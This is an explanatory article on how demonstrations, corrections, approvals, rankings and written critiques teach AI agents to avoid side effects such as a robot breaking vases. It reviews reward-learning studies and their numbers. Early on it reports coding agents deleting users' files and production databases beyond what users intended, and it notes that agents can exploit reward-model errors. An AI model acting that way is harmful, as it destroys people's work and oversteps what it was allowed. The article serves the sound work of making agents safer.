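# Which kinds of human feedback most cheaply teach an AI agent what to avoid

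## The five kinds of feedback and what each one records

Developers often use human feedback to train AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as robots or language models that use tools. People respond to what an agent does, or show it what to do, and a training program adjusts the agent to fit that feedback. This is useful when nobody can list in advance everything the agent should avoid.

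A developer whose agent does its job well but occasionally does something harmful can pay for only a limited number of hours of people's time. In those hours, people can show the agent safe behaviour, correct it, approve or reject its actions, rank alternatives, or write down what was wrong. Which of these is the best value depends first on what each one records.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) simulates an indoor robot that has to reach a goal by a short path. The robot's reward function, the rule that scores its actions, covers only the trip, so the robot may break a vase in its way. The broken vase is a side effect, an undesired result of the agent's actions that its stated goal does not mention. In the simulation, a vase broken on carpet counts as mild damage and one broken on a hard floor counts as severe.

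The coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it sometimes deletes the user's files without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. In July 2026 the company investigated a handful of reports that a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding team, said this usually happened when the user had given the agent full access and was running it without its protections. The model would try to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory and delete the home directory by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that some developers' entire production databases disappeared. An agent running on Anthropic's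 Claude Code also deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026).

Such cases happen "extremely rarely", according to a statement by Sottiaux quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, though still at low absolute rates. OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 to take potentially destructive actions, which leaves developers with fewer examples to train on.

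### What the annotator sees and does

An annotator is a person who gives feedback for training, and a query is a request to an annotator for one piece of feedback. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of the agent. Anand and Saisubramanian work through examples of four of the five kinds for the vase robot, and they record every answer as a situation, an action, and a label of acceptable or unacceptable.

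For a demonstration, the annotator sees a situation, such as a robot in a corridor with a vase ahead, and performs the task safely by steering around the vase. With a language model, the annotator writes the safe answer. The stored data point is the situation and the demonstrated action, or a whole trajectory. Anand and Saisubramanian label the action the robot would have taken acceptable if it matches the demonstration and unacceptable if it differs. This rule is crude because if the annotator passes the vase on the left and the robot would have passed it safely on the right, the robot's harmless action is labeled unacceptable.

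For a correction, the annotator watches the robot follow its own path and steps in when it is about to hit the vase, replacing its action with an acceptable one (or the least harmful one, if every available action does damage). The data point holds the situation, the robot's action and the replacement. The simulation then treats every action except the replacement as unacceptable in that situation, which is again a strong conclusion to draw from one answer.

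Timing also affects what a correction records. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish improvements that people make after a run from interventions during it. A correction made after the run leaves the full uncorrected trajectory on record, while an intervention cuts it short, so we can only estimate whether the vase would have broken. The simplest correction is an emergency stop, which halts the agent without proposing an alternative. Kaufmann and colleagues consider these stops too rare and too uninformative to train on alone, and recommend them only as a supplement.

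Approval requires less from the annotator, who sees one situation and one action, such as "move forward" with the vase directly ahead, and answers yes or no. The developer stores the situation, the action and the answer. Anand and Saisubramanian also test a richer version in which the annotator marks each rejected action as mild or severe.

In a ranking, the annotator sees two or more alternatives and orders them from better to worse. The vase robot offers two actions in the same situation, and the annotator picks the safer one. In other robot studies, people compare two recorded stretches of behaviour. The data point is the alternatives and their order. For a language model, this is usually a preference pair, a better and a worse answer to the same request.

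A critique is a written description, in ordinary language, of what the agent did wrong. After watching the robot's run, an annotator might write, "It cut the corner and knocked over the vase. It should keep clear of anything breakable." The developer stores the text with the trajectory, sometimes marking the moment it refers to. Anand and Saisubramanian do not test written critiques, and their severity labels are the closest equivalent.

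Text must be converted before a training program can use it as a score. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentiment classifier, a program that turns a comment into −1, 0 or +1. For the comment above, it would record the disapproval but lose the corner, the vase and the general rule. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that loses less information, in which a language model reads the comment and revises a reward function written as computer code.

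### Other names for the same things

Researchers classify feedback in several ways and use conflicting terms. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions along which feedback varies. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, uses four categories. "Critique" is the term most likely to mislead, since Kaufmann and colleagues use it for a direct verdict, often just yes or no. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

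| Kind | Metz and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Demonstrative | Initialization, outside the main classes | Showing |
| Correction | Corrective | Improvements; emergency stops | Evaluating |
| Approval | Quantitative | Critique | Categorizing |
| Ranking | Comparative | Comparisons | Sorting |
| Critique | Descriptive | Natural language | No category of its own; verbal advice falls under showing |

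Two of the nine dimensions bear directly on avoidance. One is whether the feedback is about something the agent did. Approvals, rankings and corrections are, so if the robot never encounters a vase while the developer is collecting data, even ten thousand approvals will contain no information about vases. A demonstration or a written rule can cover a situation the agent has not yet reached. The other dimension is whether the feedback is absolute or relative, which is easier to explain after describing what happens to the data.

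### How stored answers become behaviour

The most direct method is imitation, in which a program trains the agent to take the same action the person took in each recorded situation. Only demonstrations, and corrections that include a replacement action, supply an action to copy. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that learning from demonstrations requires good demonstrations, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

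A second route is a penalty function, a learned rule that assigns a cost to harmful actions. In the vase simulation, Anand and Saisubramanian turn the labels into penalties of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. Annotators cannot label every situation, so the researchers train a classifier to predict the severity of actions that nobody has judged. The robot then plans with a combined score, which, with the penalty written as a cost, is:

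total reward = θ₁ × task reward − θ₂ × penalty

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ set how much the task matters relative to the damage. Suppose both are 1, the robot loses one point per step, and a shortcut through the vase saves seven steps. The robot will take the shortcut if the vase stands on carpet, because the 7 points it saves exceed the 5-point damage penalty, and go around if the vase stands on a hard floor. A plain "no" from an annotator does not distinguish the two cases, and the researchers then treat the action as severe. A robot that learned only from plain approvals would therefore make the seven-step detour on carpet as well.

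The third route goes through a reward model, a model trained on human feedback to score behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, built such models for simulated control tasks, using computer-generated feedback in place of human answers. When the answer is a number, such as a rating from 1 to 10, training pushes the model's score towards that number. For a comparison, training adjusts the scores so that they predict which alternative the person chose. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is, in its simplest form:

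probability that A beats B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the model's total scores for the two trajectories. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0, the formula predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the agent tries many actions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Because the agent can practise on runs that no person has looked at, a modest number of human answers can shape a lot of behaviour, but the agent may also learn to exploit mistakes in the scores. Some developers of language models now skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs.

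Developers can use the same kind of feedback in more than one way. In the control tasks, Metz and colleagues gave the reward model corrections as comparisons in which the corrected trajectory was preferred to the original. They also paired each demonstration with random behaviour and marked the demonstration as preferred. The reward doesn't have to come from a person each time. To make GPT-5.3-Codex less destructive, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it left those edits alone.

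### Absolute and relative feedback

Absolute feedback is a judgment of one thing by itself, such as "this action is unacceptable." Relative feedback is a comparison of two or more things, such as "this action is better than that one." Metz and colleagues classify approvals and demonstrations as absolute, and rankings and corrections as relative. A written critique can be either, depending on what the annotator writes.

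The difference matters for avoidance because the better of two options can still be harmful. Suppose both of the robot's proposed paths go through a vase, one on carpet and one on a hard floor. An annotator will rightly prefer the carpet, but the stored answer doesn't show that both paths are unacceptable. Cui and colleagues describe the same problem with their warehouse robot, where a teacher shown two equally bad ways of gripping an object cannot express how the robot should grip it.

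Collecting more rankings does not close this gap. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of −98 and −100 give the same 88% probability that the higher-scored action is preferred as scores of 2 and 0. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank actions correctly and still have no threshold separating harmful actions from harmless ones. That may be enough if a safe option is always available and always ranks first, but a coding agent needs the threshold to decide whether to run a command or stop and ask the user. Converting rankings into absolute labels does not supply it. The vase simulation labels the preferred action "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable". When both are unsafe, the choice between them is random, so one harmful action is recorded as safe.

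One weakness of absolute verdicts is that people have to keep a consistent standard in their heads. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people tend to judge against an unspoken baseline, which is how the agent currently behaves. An annotator who has just watched the robot smash three vases may pass a run that chips one, and reject the same run a month later. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the annotator can see the baseline, and people generally find them easier to give than ratings. A developer can also choose the baseline. If one of the alternatives is always standing still or another path known to be safe, a ranking comes close to an absolute verdict on the other. A correction has a similar advantage when the replacement is harmless, but not when the annotator could only pick the least bad action.

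### What "cheap" has to include

The most visible burden on the person is the time each answer takes, and richer answers usually take longer. That time also costs more when the answer requires expertise. Almost anyone can see that a vase is broken, but judging whether a command will wipe out a user's work takes someone who can read the command. Anand and Saisubramanian assign each kind of feedback a value for the time or mental effort it takes and a probability that the person will answer at all.

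The total time a person spends giving feedback depends on how long each answer takes and how many answers the agent needs before it reliably avoids the harm. A hundred five-second verdicts take more than eight minutes, so a one-minute correction that teaches the agent the same thing is quicker.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback a human gives is immediate and accurate, which is a reasonable simplification in a simulation. Real annotators make mistakes and disagree, so a developer may have to pay several people to judge the same item.

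Finding examples also takes time. A simulation can place the robot in front of a vase whenever needed, but someone has to search for the sessions in which a coding agent deleted files. If one session in a thousand contains such a deletion and a reviewer needs two minutes per session, finding each one takes about 33 hours on average, before anyone writes a critique or makes a correction.

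## How much one answer tells the learner about a harm

When an example of a harm takes 33 hours to find, it matters how much an agent can learn from each answer about it. Different kinds of answer, such as a click on "no" and a demonstrated route around the vase, are hard to compare directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them on one scale by treating every piece of feedback as a choice. The person picked one of several options, probably because it led to better behaviour than the others.

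### Feedback as a choice

To use this idea, a developer first specifies the options the person could choose from. In a ranking, these are the options shown on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have taken. With an emergency stop, they are pressing the button or leaving it alone. The developer also specifies which behaviour each option stands for, since a program can score a robot's path but not a button press. Pressing stop stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving the button alone stands for the path the robot was about to complete.

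The probability that the person picks an option is then proportional to

exp(β × reward of the behaviour the option stands for)

β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rarer. For a choice between two paths, the probability of choosing each one follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with each path's score multiplied by β. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

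### The vase in numbers

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a 4-step path that breaks a vase or a 10-step path that avoids it. The robot loses 1 point per step, and the learner has to estimate the penalty p for breaking the vase. The short path scores −4 − p and the long path scores −10. If an annotator who makes no mistakes prefers the long path, then −10 > −4 − p, so p > 6.

The penalty p could still be 7 or 7,000, and whether a 30-step detour is worthwhile depends on which. If the annotator would rather lose the vase than have the robot take 30 steps, p is below 26. Each further comparison can at best halve the remaining range, so five well-chosen ones would shrink it from 20 points to less than 1.

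Annotators' mistakes weaken these conclusions. Suppose the learner initially thinks penalties of 4 and 8 are equally likely. With β = 1, an annotator picks the long path 88% of the time if the penalty is 8 and 12% of the time if it is 4, so that choice makes 8 about seven times as likely as 4. With β = 0.1, the percentages are 55 and 45, so the same choice makes 8 only about 1.2 times as likely as 4.

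The table applies the same reasoning to other answers, assuming that the annotator makes no mistakes and that standing still carries no penalty. Here g is the value of reaching the goal.

| Answer | What the person turned down | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the 4-step path | The 4-step path, in favour of whatever the person expected | p > 6, if the person expected the 10-step path |
| Corrects the 4-step path to the 10-step path | The 4-step path | p > 6 |
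| Demonstrates the 10-step path | Every other path, including a 7-step one across a rug, and not going at all | p > 6; crossing the rug costs more than 3; g > 10 |
| Stops the robot after 2 steps, just before the vase | Letting it finish | p > g − 2 |
| Ranks a 4-step path above a 6-step path when both break the vase | The 6-step path | Nothing about p |

The rejection is hard to interpret because people judge against an unspoken baseline. Jeon and colleagues take that baseline to be the path the person expected, which the learner cannot see. If the annotator imagined a 5-step route around the vase when no such route exists, the "no" shows only that p is greater than 1.

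Jeon and colleagues treat a correction as a comparison, but they also describe a richer version for when a person physically pushes a robot. In that version, the learner treats the person's push as better than every other push they could have given. If one of those other pushes would have produced an 8-step path that grazed the vase, the learner can also conclude that the penalty for grazing it is greater than 2.

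A demonstration lets the learner draw the most conclusions at once, but the learner has to guess which options the person considered. If someone never noticed the route across the rug, their choice expresses no opinion about rugs, but the learner will still infer a penalty of more than 3. Jeon and colleagues call this a major concern with the whole approach.

The emergency stop can reveal more about the vase than the comparison did. If the learner already knows that reaching the goal is worth 20 points, one stop shows that the penalty exceeds 18. Otherwise, it learns only how the damage compares with the value of reaching the goal. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also uses the timing of stops. In their model, the chance of a stop rises as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so the learner also gets evidence from each moment when the supervisor could have stopped the robot but didn't.

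How much an answer tells the learner also depends on what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava and a person who could either correct it or switch it off. When every available correction led through the lava, switching the robot off made a learner that took this into account more confident that lava was bad. But the learner did worse if it assumed that the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback in this way when they did not.

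A person who writes a critique chooses from all the things they might have said. Jeon and colleagues interpret "Avoid the rug" as all the paths that stay off the rug, weighted equally. One sentence can therefore cover thousands of paths, if a program can work out which paths the sentence allows.

In the last row of the table, the vase penalty appears in both totals and cancels out. The penalty also has no effect on the comparison when neither path goes near a vase, which is the usual case when a harm is rare. If one coding session in a thousand contains an unwanted deletion, only about one in 500 random pairs of sessions contains one.

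### Cutting down the possible rewards

We can plot each possible reward function as a point, with the step penalty, c, on the horizontal axis and the vase penalty, p, on the vertical axis. When the annotator prefers the 10-step path, this preference implies that 10c is less than 4c + p, so p is greater than 6c. The learner can then rule out every reward function on or below the line p = 6c, which passes through the origin.

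The surviving side is a half-space. With three or more unknown weights the line becomes a flat surface, but it still divides the possibilities in two. In general, each contrast between a chosen path and a rejected one gives a condition of the form

weights · (features of the chosen path − features of the rejected path) ≥ 0

where the features are whatever the reward depends on, such as steps taken and vases broken, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature difference and adding the results. After several answers, only a wedge of possible rewards remains. A narrower wedge means the learner has less left to guess. Ranking the 4-step path above the 6-step path, with a broken vase in both, shows only that c is positive. The cut is vertical, and every value of p survives.

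Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between a comparison and a demonstration with a robot crossing a room that contains a rug. One comparison rules out all the reward functions under which walking on the rug is good. Both paths in the comparison end at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal. One demonstration rules out the same reward functions, along with those under which reaching the goal is bad or dirtying the rug is good. Both results assume an annotator who never errs. With a finite β, the reward functions that would have been ruled out become less likely but remain possible.

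### Every possible answer of each kind

In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* (2025), Larian, Belsare and colleagues compared how far each kind of feedback narrows the set of possible rewards. They simulated a grid of two rows and three columns, with one cell of a different colour and a goal in the corner. They generated 3 million random paths of up to ten steps and used them to produce 3 million comparisons, along with corrections and emergency stops. For the demonstrations, they computed the best path from each of the five other cells and compared each one with 100 random paths. Comparisons left the smallest set of possible rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

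The order reflects which paths each kind of feedback can contrast. A comparison can contrast any two paths, while a correction contrasts two paths with the same start. A demonstration contrasts a best path with others from the same start, and a stop contrasts a path with its own beginning. Corrections, demonstrations and stops are therefore all special cases of comparisons. Answering every possible comparison would provide all the information the other kinds could, so comparisons rank first almost by definition.

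Larian and colleagues prove that an emergency stop can teach the learner only about features on the robot's route. The stopped run and the full run are identical up to the stop, so when the learner subtracts one from the other, only features from that route remain. However many times the supervisor stops the robot along a corridor with a vase, the learner finds out nothing about a rug in another room. It can learn about the rug from a comparison between the corridor route and a route over the rug.

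The lemma is correct, but it is a weaker argument against stops than it seems. Comparing two runs through the same corridor also reveals nothing about the rug. The 2×3 grid has only two colours, so a run that crosses both has already met every feature, and the lemma excludes nothing for that run. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adds the assumption the proof needs, that at least one comparison has an answer the stops do not already imply. A developer trying to prevent a particular harm may also need only the information from the run in which that harm was about to happen.

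The larger problem is that the ranking describes all possible feedback of each kind, which nobody can collect. At five seconds each, the 3 million comparisons for a world with six cells would take one person about two years of full-time work. The 2025 paper does not count this time. It leaves human effort to future work, including the contrast between low-effort stops and high-effort demonstrations.

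### The first few answers

In a second experiment in the same paper, closer to a developer's situation, Larian and colleagues gave a simulated learner one answer at a time and measured its regret, the reward it loses by acting on what it has learned instead of acting perfectly. Averaged over 20 runs, regret fell to nearly zero after four demonstrations. With up to 40 comparisons, it fell and then levelled off above zero. Corrections reduced regret faster than comparisons did, and with stops it fluctuated without settling.

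Demonstrations thus moved from third place to first. Comparisons made the learner more certain about the reward function than corrections did, but corrections led to better behaviour. The researchers attribute this better behaviour to corrections working well in tasks where the robot has to reach a goal. A developer who only wants the agent to behave well can accept some remaining uncertainty about the reward.

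The 2026 follow-up measured the range of rewards consistent with a small number of answers, again in a simulated grid with two features. With five answers of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest range, followed by comparisons, corrections and then stops. One demonstration was enough to leave a narrow range, and further demonstrations changed it little. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow the range about as much, and the range was still wide after 20 corrections or 20 stops.

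This suggests that, in that grid, demonstrations teach more per minute than comparisons if each demonstration takes less than about 15 times as long as a comparison. The figure assumes perfect answers and randomly chosen comparisons, so it is a starting point for weighing the two and shouldn't be applied to a coding agent.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when the learner could choose its own questions. In simulated 25×25 grids, demonstrations were best early, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. A learner that could use both ended with lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons.

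The choice of question can matter more than the kind of feedback. In the follow-up, Larian and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to reach a goal without entering lava. The robot lost 8 points for stepping on lava and 2 for standing next to it. With randomly chosen questions, emergency stops did better than comparisons, the reverse of the 2025 order. The stops tended to come just before the robot would have entered the lava, whereas the two random paths in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it. When a program that knew the true reward selected the most informative layouts and questions, every kind of feedback brought regret close to zero on layouts the robot had not seen. Stops required an average of 12 different layouts, though, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations.

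For every kind of feedback, the variety of environments matters. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward undetermined if another environment offers contrasts that the first lacks. For example, if every vase in a house stands on a rug and every rug has a vase on it, no answer collected there can separate the penalty for breaking a vase from the penalty for crossing a rug. A few questions in a second house, with a vase on a bare floor, would separate the two.

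### When people make mistakes

All these rankings assume a nearly perfect teacher. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens as β falls. They simulated people navigating a grid of coloured cells and calculated how much the learner could expect to learn from the best available question for each kind of feedback. Even when the simulated person was equally reliable at every kind, demonstrations were the most informative when the person was accurate (high β), but comparisons were more informative when the person was error-prone (low β).

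This is because a demonstrator with shaky control can go wrong in many directions, and most of the resulting paths reveal little about the vase. A comparison offers only two paths, which the developer can choose so that one breaks the vase and the other doesn't. But in a small worked example, Ghosal and colleagues show that comparisons lose their advantage when the reward could depend on many separate things, because most questions then concern something irrelevant. So comparisons suit error-prone annotators best when the developer already knows which harm to ask about.

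People may also be more reliable at one kind of feedback than another, but many researchers use the same reliability parameter β for every kind, often setting it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β separately for each kind by giving people a known reward function and measuring how well their answers matched it. They used four such functions with five answers for each, so a developer who copied the method would need 20 calibration answers per kind before training began.

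Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. In the earlier example, the learner is choosing between vase penalties of 4 and 8. If the true penalty is 8 but the annotator picks the short path by mistake, a learner that assumes β = 1 will consider the wrong penalty about seven times as likely as the right one. A learner that assumes β = 10 will consider it about 485 million times as likely, and will have no reason to ask about the vase again. Setting β too low gives correct answers less weight, so the learner needs more queries, but it rarely becomes so confident in a wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

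They also tested the method on seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard, with slippery controls and a grid that moved at six steps per second, but let people take as long as they liked over the comparisons. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study shows that a difficult interface can change which feedback is worth requesting, but with seven people and deliberately awkward controls, it can't show that demonstrations are generally less reliable than comparisons.

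Some errors do not fit the formula at all. Estimating β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11 (0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour) for simulated demonstrators who were both short-sighted and preoccupied with extreme events. It did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of a good outcome. This failure is worrying for teaching avoidance, because a person who expects the robot to miss the vase will confidently demonstrate risky paths.

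The formula also underestimates how often annotators make mistakes about severe harms, because its predicted error rate falls as the stakes rise. With β = 1 and a vase penalty of 20, the predicted chance that an annotator wrongly prefers the 4-step path is below one in a million, but an annotator who did not see the vase would choose that path every time.

### Reward models trained on thousands of answers

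Real reward models are usually neural networks with far more than two unknown weights, so the wedge picture may not predict which feedback works best for them. Metz and colleagues tested this in the simulated control tasks, using ten environments where agents learned to walk, swim, drive in traffic or move a robot arm. They generated 10,000 examples of each of six kinds of feedback, most covering up to 50 steps of behaviour. The kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two forms of "description", one that gave a value to a group of similar moments and one that compared two such groups.

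Descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. When Metz and colleagues used fewer examples, performance declined relatively little with comparisons but noticeably with ratings and descriptions. In the grids, by contrast, demonstrations did best when feedback was limited. One likely reason for the difference is that Metz and colleagues paired each demonstration with random behaviour, which reduced a detailed answer to a single easy comparison.

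Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. (They call the amount of error β, so a higher β in their paper means worse answers.) As the errors grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Ghosal and colleagues measured something different, so their result for comparisons only seems to contradict this one. They let the learner pick the most informative pair, while Metz and colleagues drew pairs from a fixed collection and added errors that mostly reversed pairs whose scores were already close.

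Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents' results, particularly when the feedback was corrections. In the humanoid walking task, agents came close to expert performance using reward models that matched the true reward poorly. A developer comparing kinds of feedback should therefore test the trained agent as well as the reward model.

The strong result for descriptions does not apply to written critiques. The simulation automatically grouped similar moments and gave the reward model the true average reward of each group as a number. A person who writes "it knocked over the vase" does not identify a group of similar moments or give its average reward.

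## Simulated tests of which kind teaches avoidance with the fewest answers

A learner can work out most of a reward function and still break vases, so a developer also needs to know how much damage an agent does after a given number of answers. Anand and Saisubramanian measured this damage in four simulated tasks. Corrections reduced it with the fewest answers, approvals took more, and rankings and demonstrations were less effective. This order depends heavily on the rules that turned each answer into labels.

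### Four tasks and a budget

| Task | What counts as harm | Can the robot avoid all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | Breaking a vase on carpet (mild) or on a hard floor (severe) | No |
| Outdoor navigation | Driving over grass (mild) or over grass with a puddle (severe) | No |
| Box pushing | Pushing an unwrapped box across a hazard zone | Yes, by spending one step on wrapping the box |
| Freeway, an Atari game | A car hitting the chicken that the agent steers across a road (severe) | Yes |

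Every task gives a penalty of 1 for an ordinary step and, as in the vase example, 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. The robot starts by treating every action as harmless. In the first three tasks, a program that has access to the true penalties acts as the annotator. For Freeway, the researchers used recordings of human players' moves and eye movements.

Every request for feedback uses some of the robot's budget. An earlier version of the work, Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2024), lists how much each request uses in the vase and box-pushing tasks.

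| Kind of feedback | Chance of an answer | Price of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 70% | 8 |
| Correction with severity | 65% | 6 |
| Approval | 50% | 9 |
| Approval with severity | 60% | 7 |
| Demonstration | 60% | 5 |

A budget of 400 allows 50 requests for corrections, 44 for approvals or 80 for demonstrations, and each request covers a batch of situations. Unanswered requests also count against the budget, so each answered batch of approvals uses 18 on average, compared with about 11 for corrections and 8 for demonstrations. The researchers chose these amounts instead of measuring them, and some are odd. A request for approvals uses nearly twice as much of the budget as one for demonstrations, and an answer that includes a severity uses less than one without.

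### How each answer becomes labels

The vase robot can move in four directions, and a correction labels all four moves, marking every one except the replacement unacceptable. A ranking produces two labels, and an approval produces one. A demonstration also produces one, for the move the robot had planned. In the grid experiments by Larian and colleagues, where demonstrations taught fastest, the learner treated each demonstration as better than many other paths. The labelling rule here discards most of that information.

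Corrections also concern damage the robot is about to do. For approvals and rankings, the program picks moves at random, including many the robot would never choose.

The biggest problem with rankings is their labelling rule. When both actions are harmless, the program picks a winner at random and marks the other action unacceptable, just as it does when both are harmful. If three in ten actions are harmful and the program draws the two actions independently, both will be harmless 49% of the time, so about half of all "unacceptable" labels will fall on harmless actions. If only one action in a hundred is harmful, 98% of them will. An answer of "no difference" would prevent these errors, but the simulated annotator cannot give it.

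### What the robots learned from one kind of feedback

In the 2024 workshop version, Anand and Saisubramanian trained a separate classifier on each kind of answer and scored its predictions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 is high only when the classifier finds most of the actions in a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. The table shows the results for vase layouts in which the robot could avoid all damage.

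| Kind of feedback | F1, harmless | F1, mild | F1, severe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Correction with severity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Approval | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Approval with severity | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Demonstration | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71% |

A correction can overstate harm. If the annotator steers the robot left around a vase, the program also marks a harmless step backwards as severe damage. Yet the classifier trained on corrections recognised harmless moves perfectly, perhaps partly because harm in this task depends mainly on where the robot is. When one move from a given place does damage, the others usually do too. In a task where only one direction is dangerous, labelling moves this way could teach the robot to avoid many safe actions.

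Plain corrections score zero for mild harm because, like a plain "no", they always count as severe. The robot therefore has no reason to choose the vase on carpet when it has to break one of the two.

Demonstrations apparently taught the classifier nothing about harm. If 71% of moves are harmless, a classifier that calls every move harmless is right 71% of the time. Its F1 score for harmless moves is 2 × 0.71 / (1 + 0.71), or about 0.83, which is almost exactly the result in the table. In the box-pushing task, both kinds of approval produced the same pattern as demonstrations.

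This may be partly because the program begins with every move recorded as harmless and retrains the classifier on that record as answers come in. If unjudged moves count as training examples, the harmless labels on all the vases that no query has covered could outweigh a handful of "no" answers about vases. This would also help explain why approvals, which change one label at a time, needed so many answers.

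Approvals scored the same with and without severity, which is surprising because adding severity lets them record mild harms. We therefore can't conclude much from this table about what severity adds to an approval. Adding severity to corrections raised accuracy from 83% to 100%.

Among these tasks, harm was rare only in Freeway, which had about 300,000 harmless situations and 4,000 severe ones. A classifier trained on players' eye movements reached 98.7% accuracy, the same as if it had called every situation harmless, and its F1 score for severe harm was zero. Demonstrations gave 78% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.03 for severe harm.

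### Other simulations that favour corrections

Corrections had done well in earlier work on side effects. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein examined how a robot could learn a penalty function from various kinds of feedback or from its own exploration. They published a longer comparison in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). In one simulation, a robot pushing a box across a room could dirty a rug, and in the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving through puddles too fast.

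Corrections again needed the fewest answers. Approvals substantially reduced the damage after 500 queries if the annotator rejected every harmful action. An annotator who rejected only severe harms taught the robot nothing about mild ones. Demonstrations did not always minimise the damage even with a larger budget, because they contained too few examples of harm and no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

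The ranking changed when the robot could not avoid all damage. Strict approvals became less useful because a plain "no" does not indicate which harm is worse, while demonstrations became about as useful as the other kinds. A developer who can't eliminate a harm should therefore ask how severe it is.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also mapped where each kind of feedback came from. Queries about random actions covered the driving world fairly evenly, while corrections and demonstrations clustered around particular routes. That helps when the robot keeps to similar routes, but a new destination could take it through places where nobody has corrected it.

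A test outside this line of work gave a similar result for corrections. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, simulated a small robotic car following set paths through three houses. At each step the car chose among 64 one-metre trajectories. Simulated teachers, programmed to keep it away from doors, stairs or chairs, intervened whenever its choice was sufficiently worse than the best one.

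The teachers could pick the best of the 64 trajectories, choose between the car's trajectory and a random one, or give a rough instruction such as "avoid doors". Picking the best trajectory consistently needed the fewest interventions. The order of the other two varied between houses. Here too, the learner got information about every alternative from one correction, because the program gave the teacher's trajectory a penalty of 0 and the other 63 a penalty of 100.

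Schmittle and colleagues also varied how much error the teacher would tolerate. The car needed more corrections from a strict teacher but learned to avoid stairs and chairs, while with a tolerant teacher it followed its path and ignored these obstacles. The tolerant teacher's corrections still levelled off, so a fall in corrections doesn't prove that an agent has become safe.

All these counts leave out the time the annotator spends watching without intervening. In the car experiments, the teacher had to be ready to intervene at each of several thousand steps. Similarly, someone supervising a coding agent might correct only one command in a thousand, but would have to read all thousand to find it.

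### Choosing the kind of feedback during training

Anand and Saisubramanian also designed adaptive feedback selection, a method that lets the robot choose which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The method repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

A clustering program groups situations with similar features. In the vase task, the features are whether a vase is present and whether the floor has carpet. The three resulting groups are empty floor, vases on carpet and vases on hard floor.

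**Ask more where the classifier was wrong.** The program compares the annotator's new answers with what the classifier predicted before it received them. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

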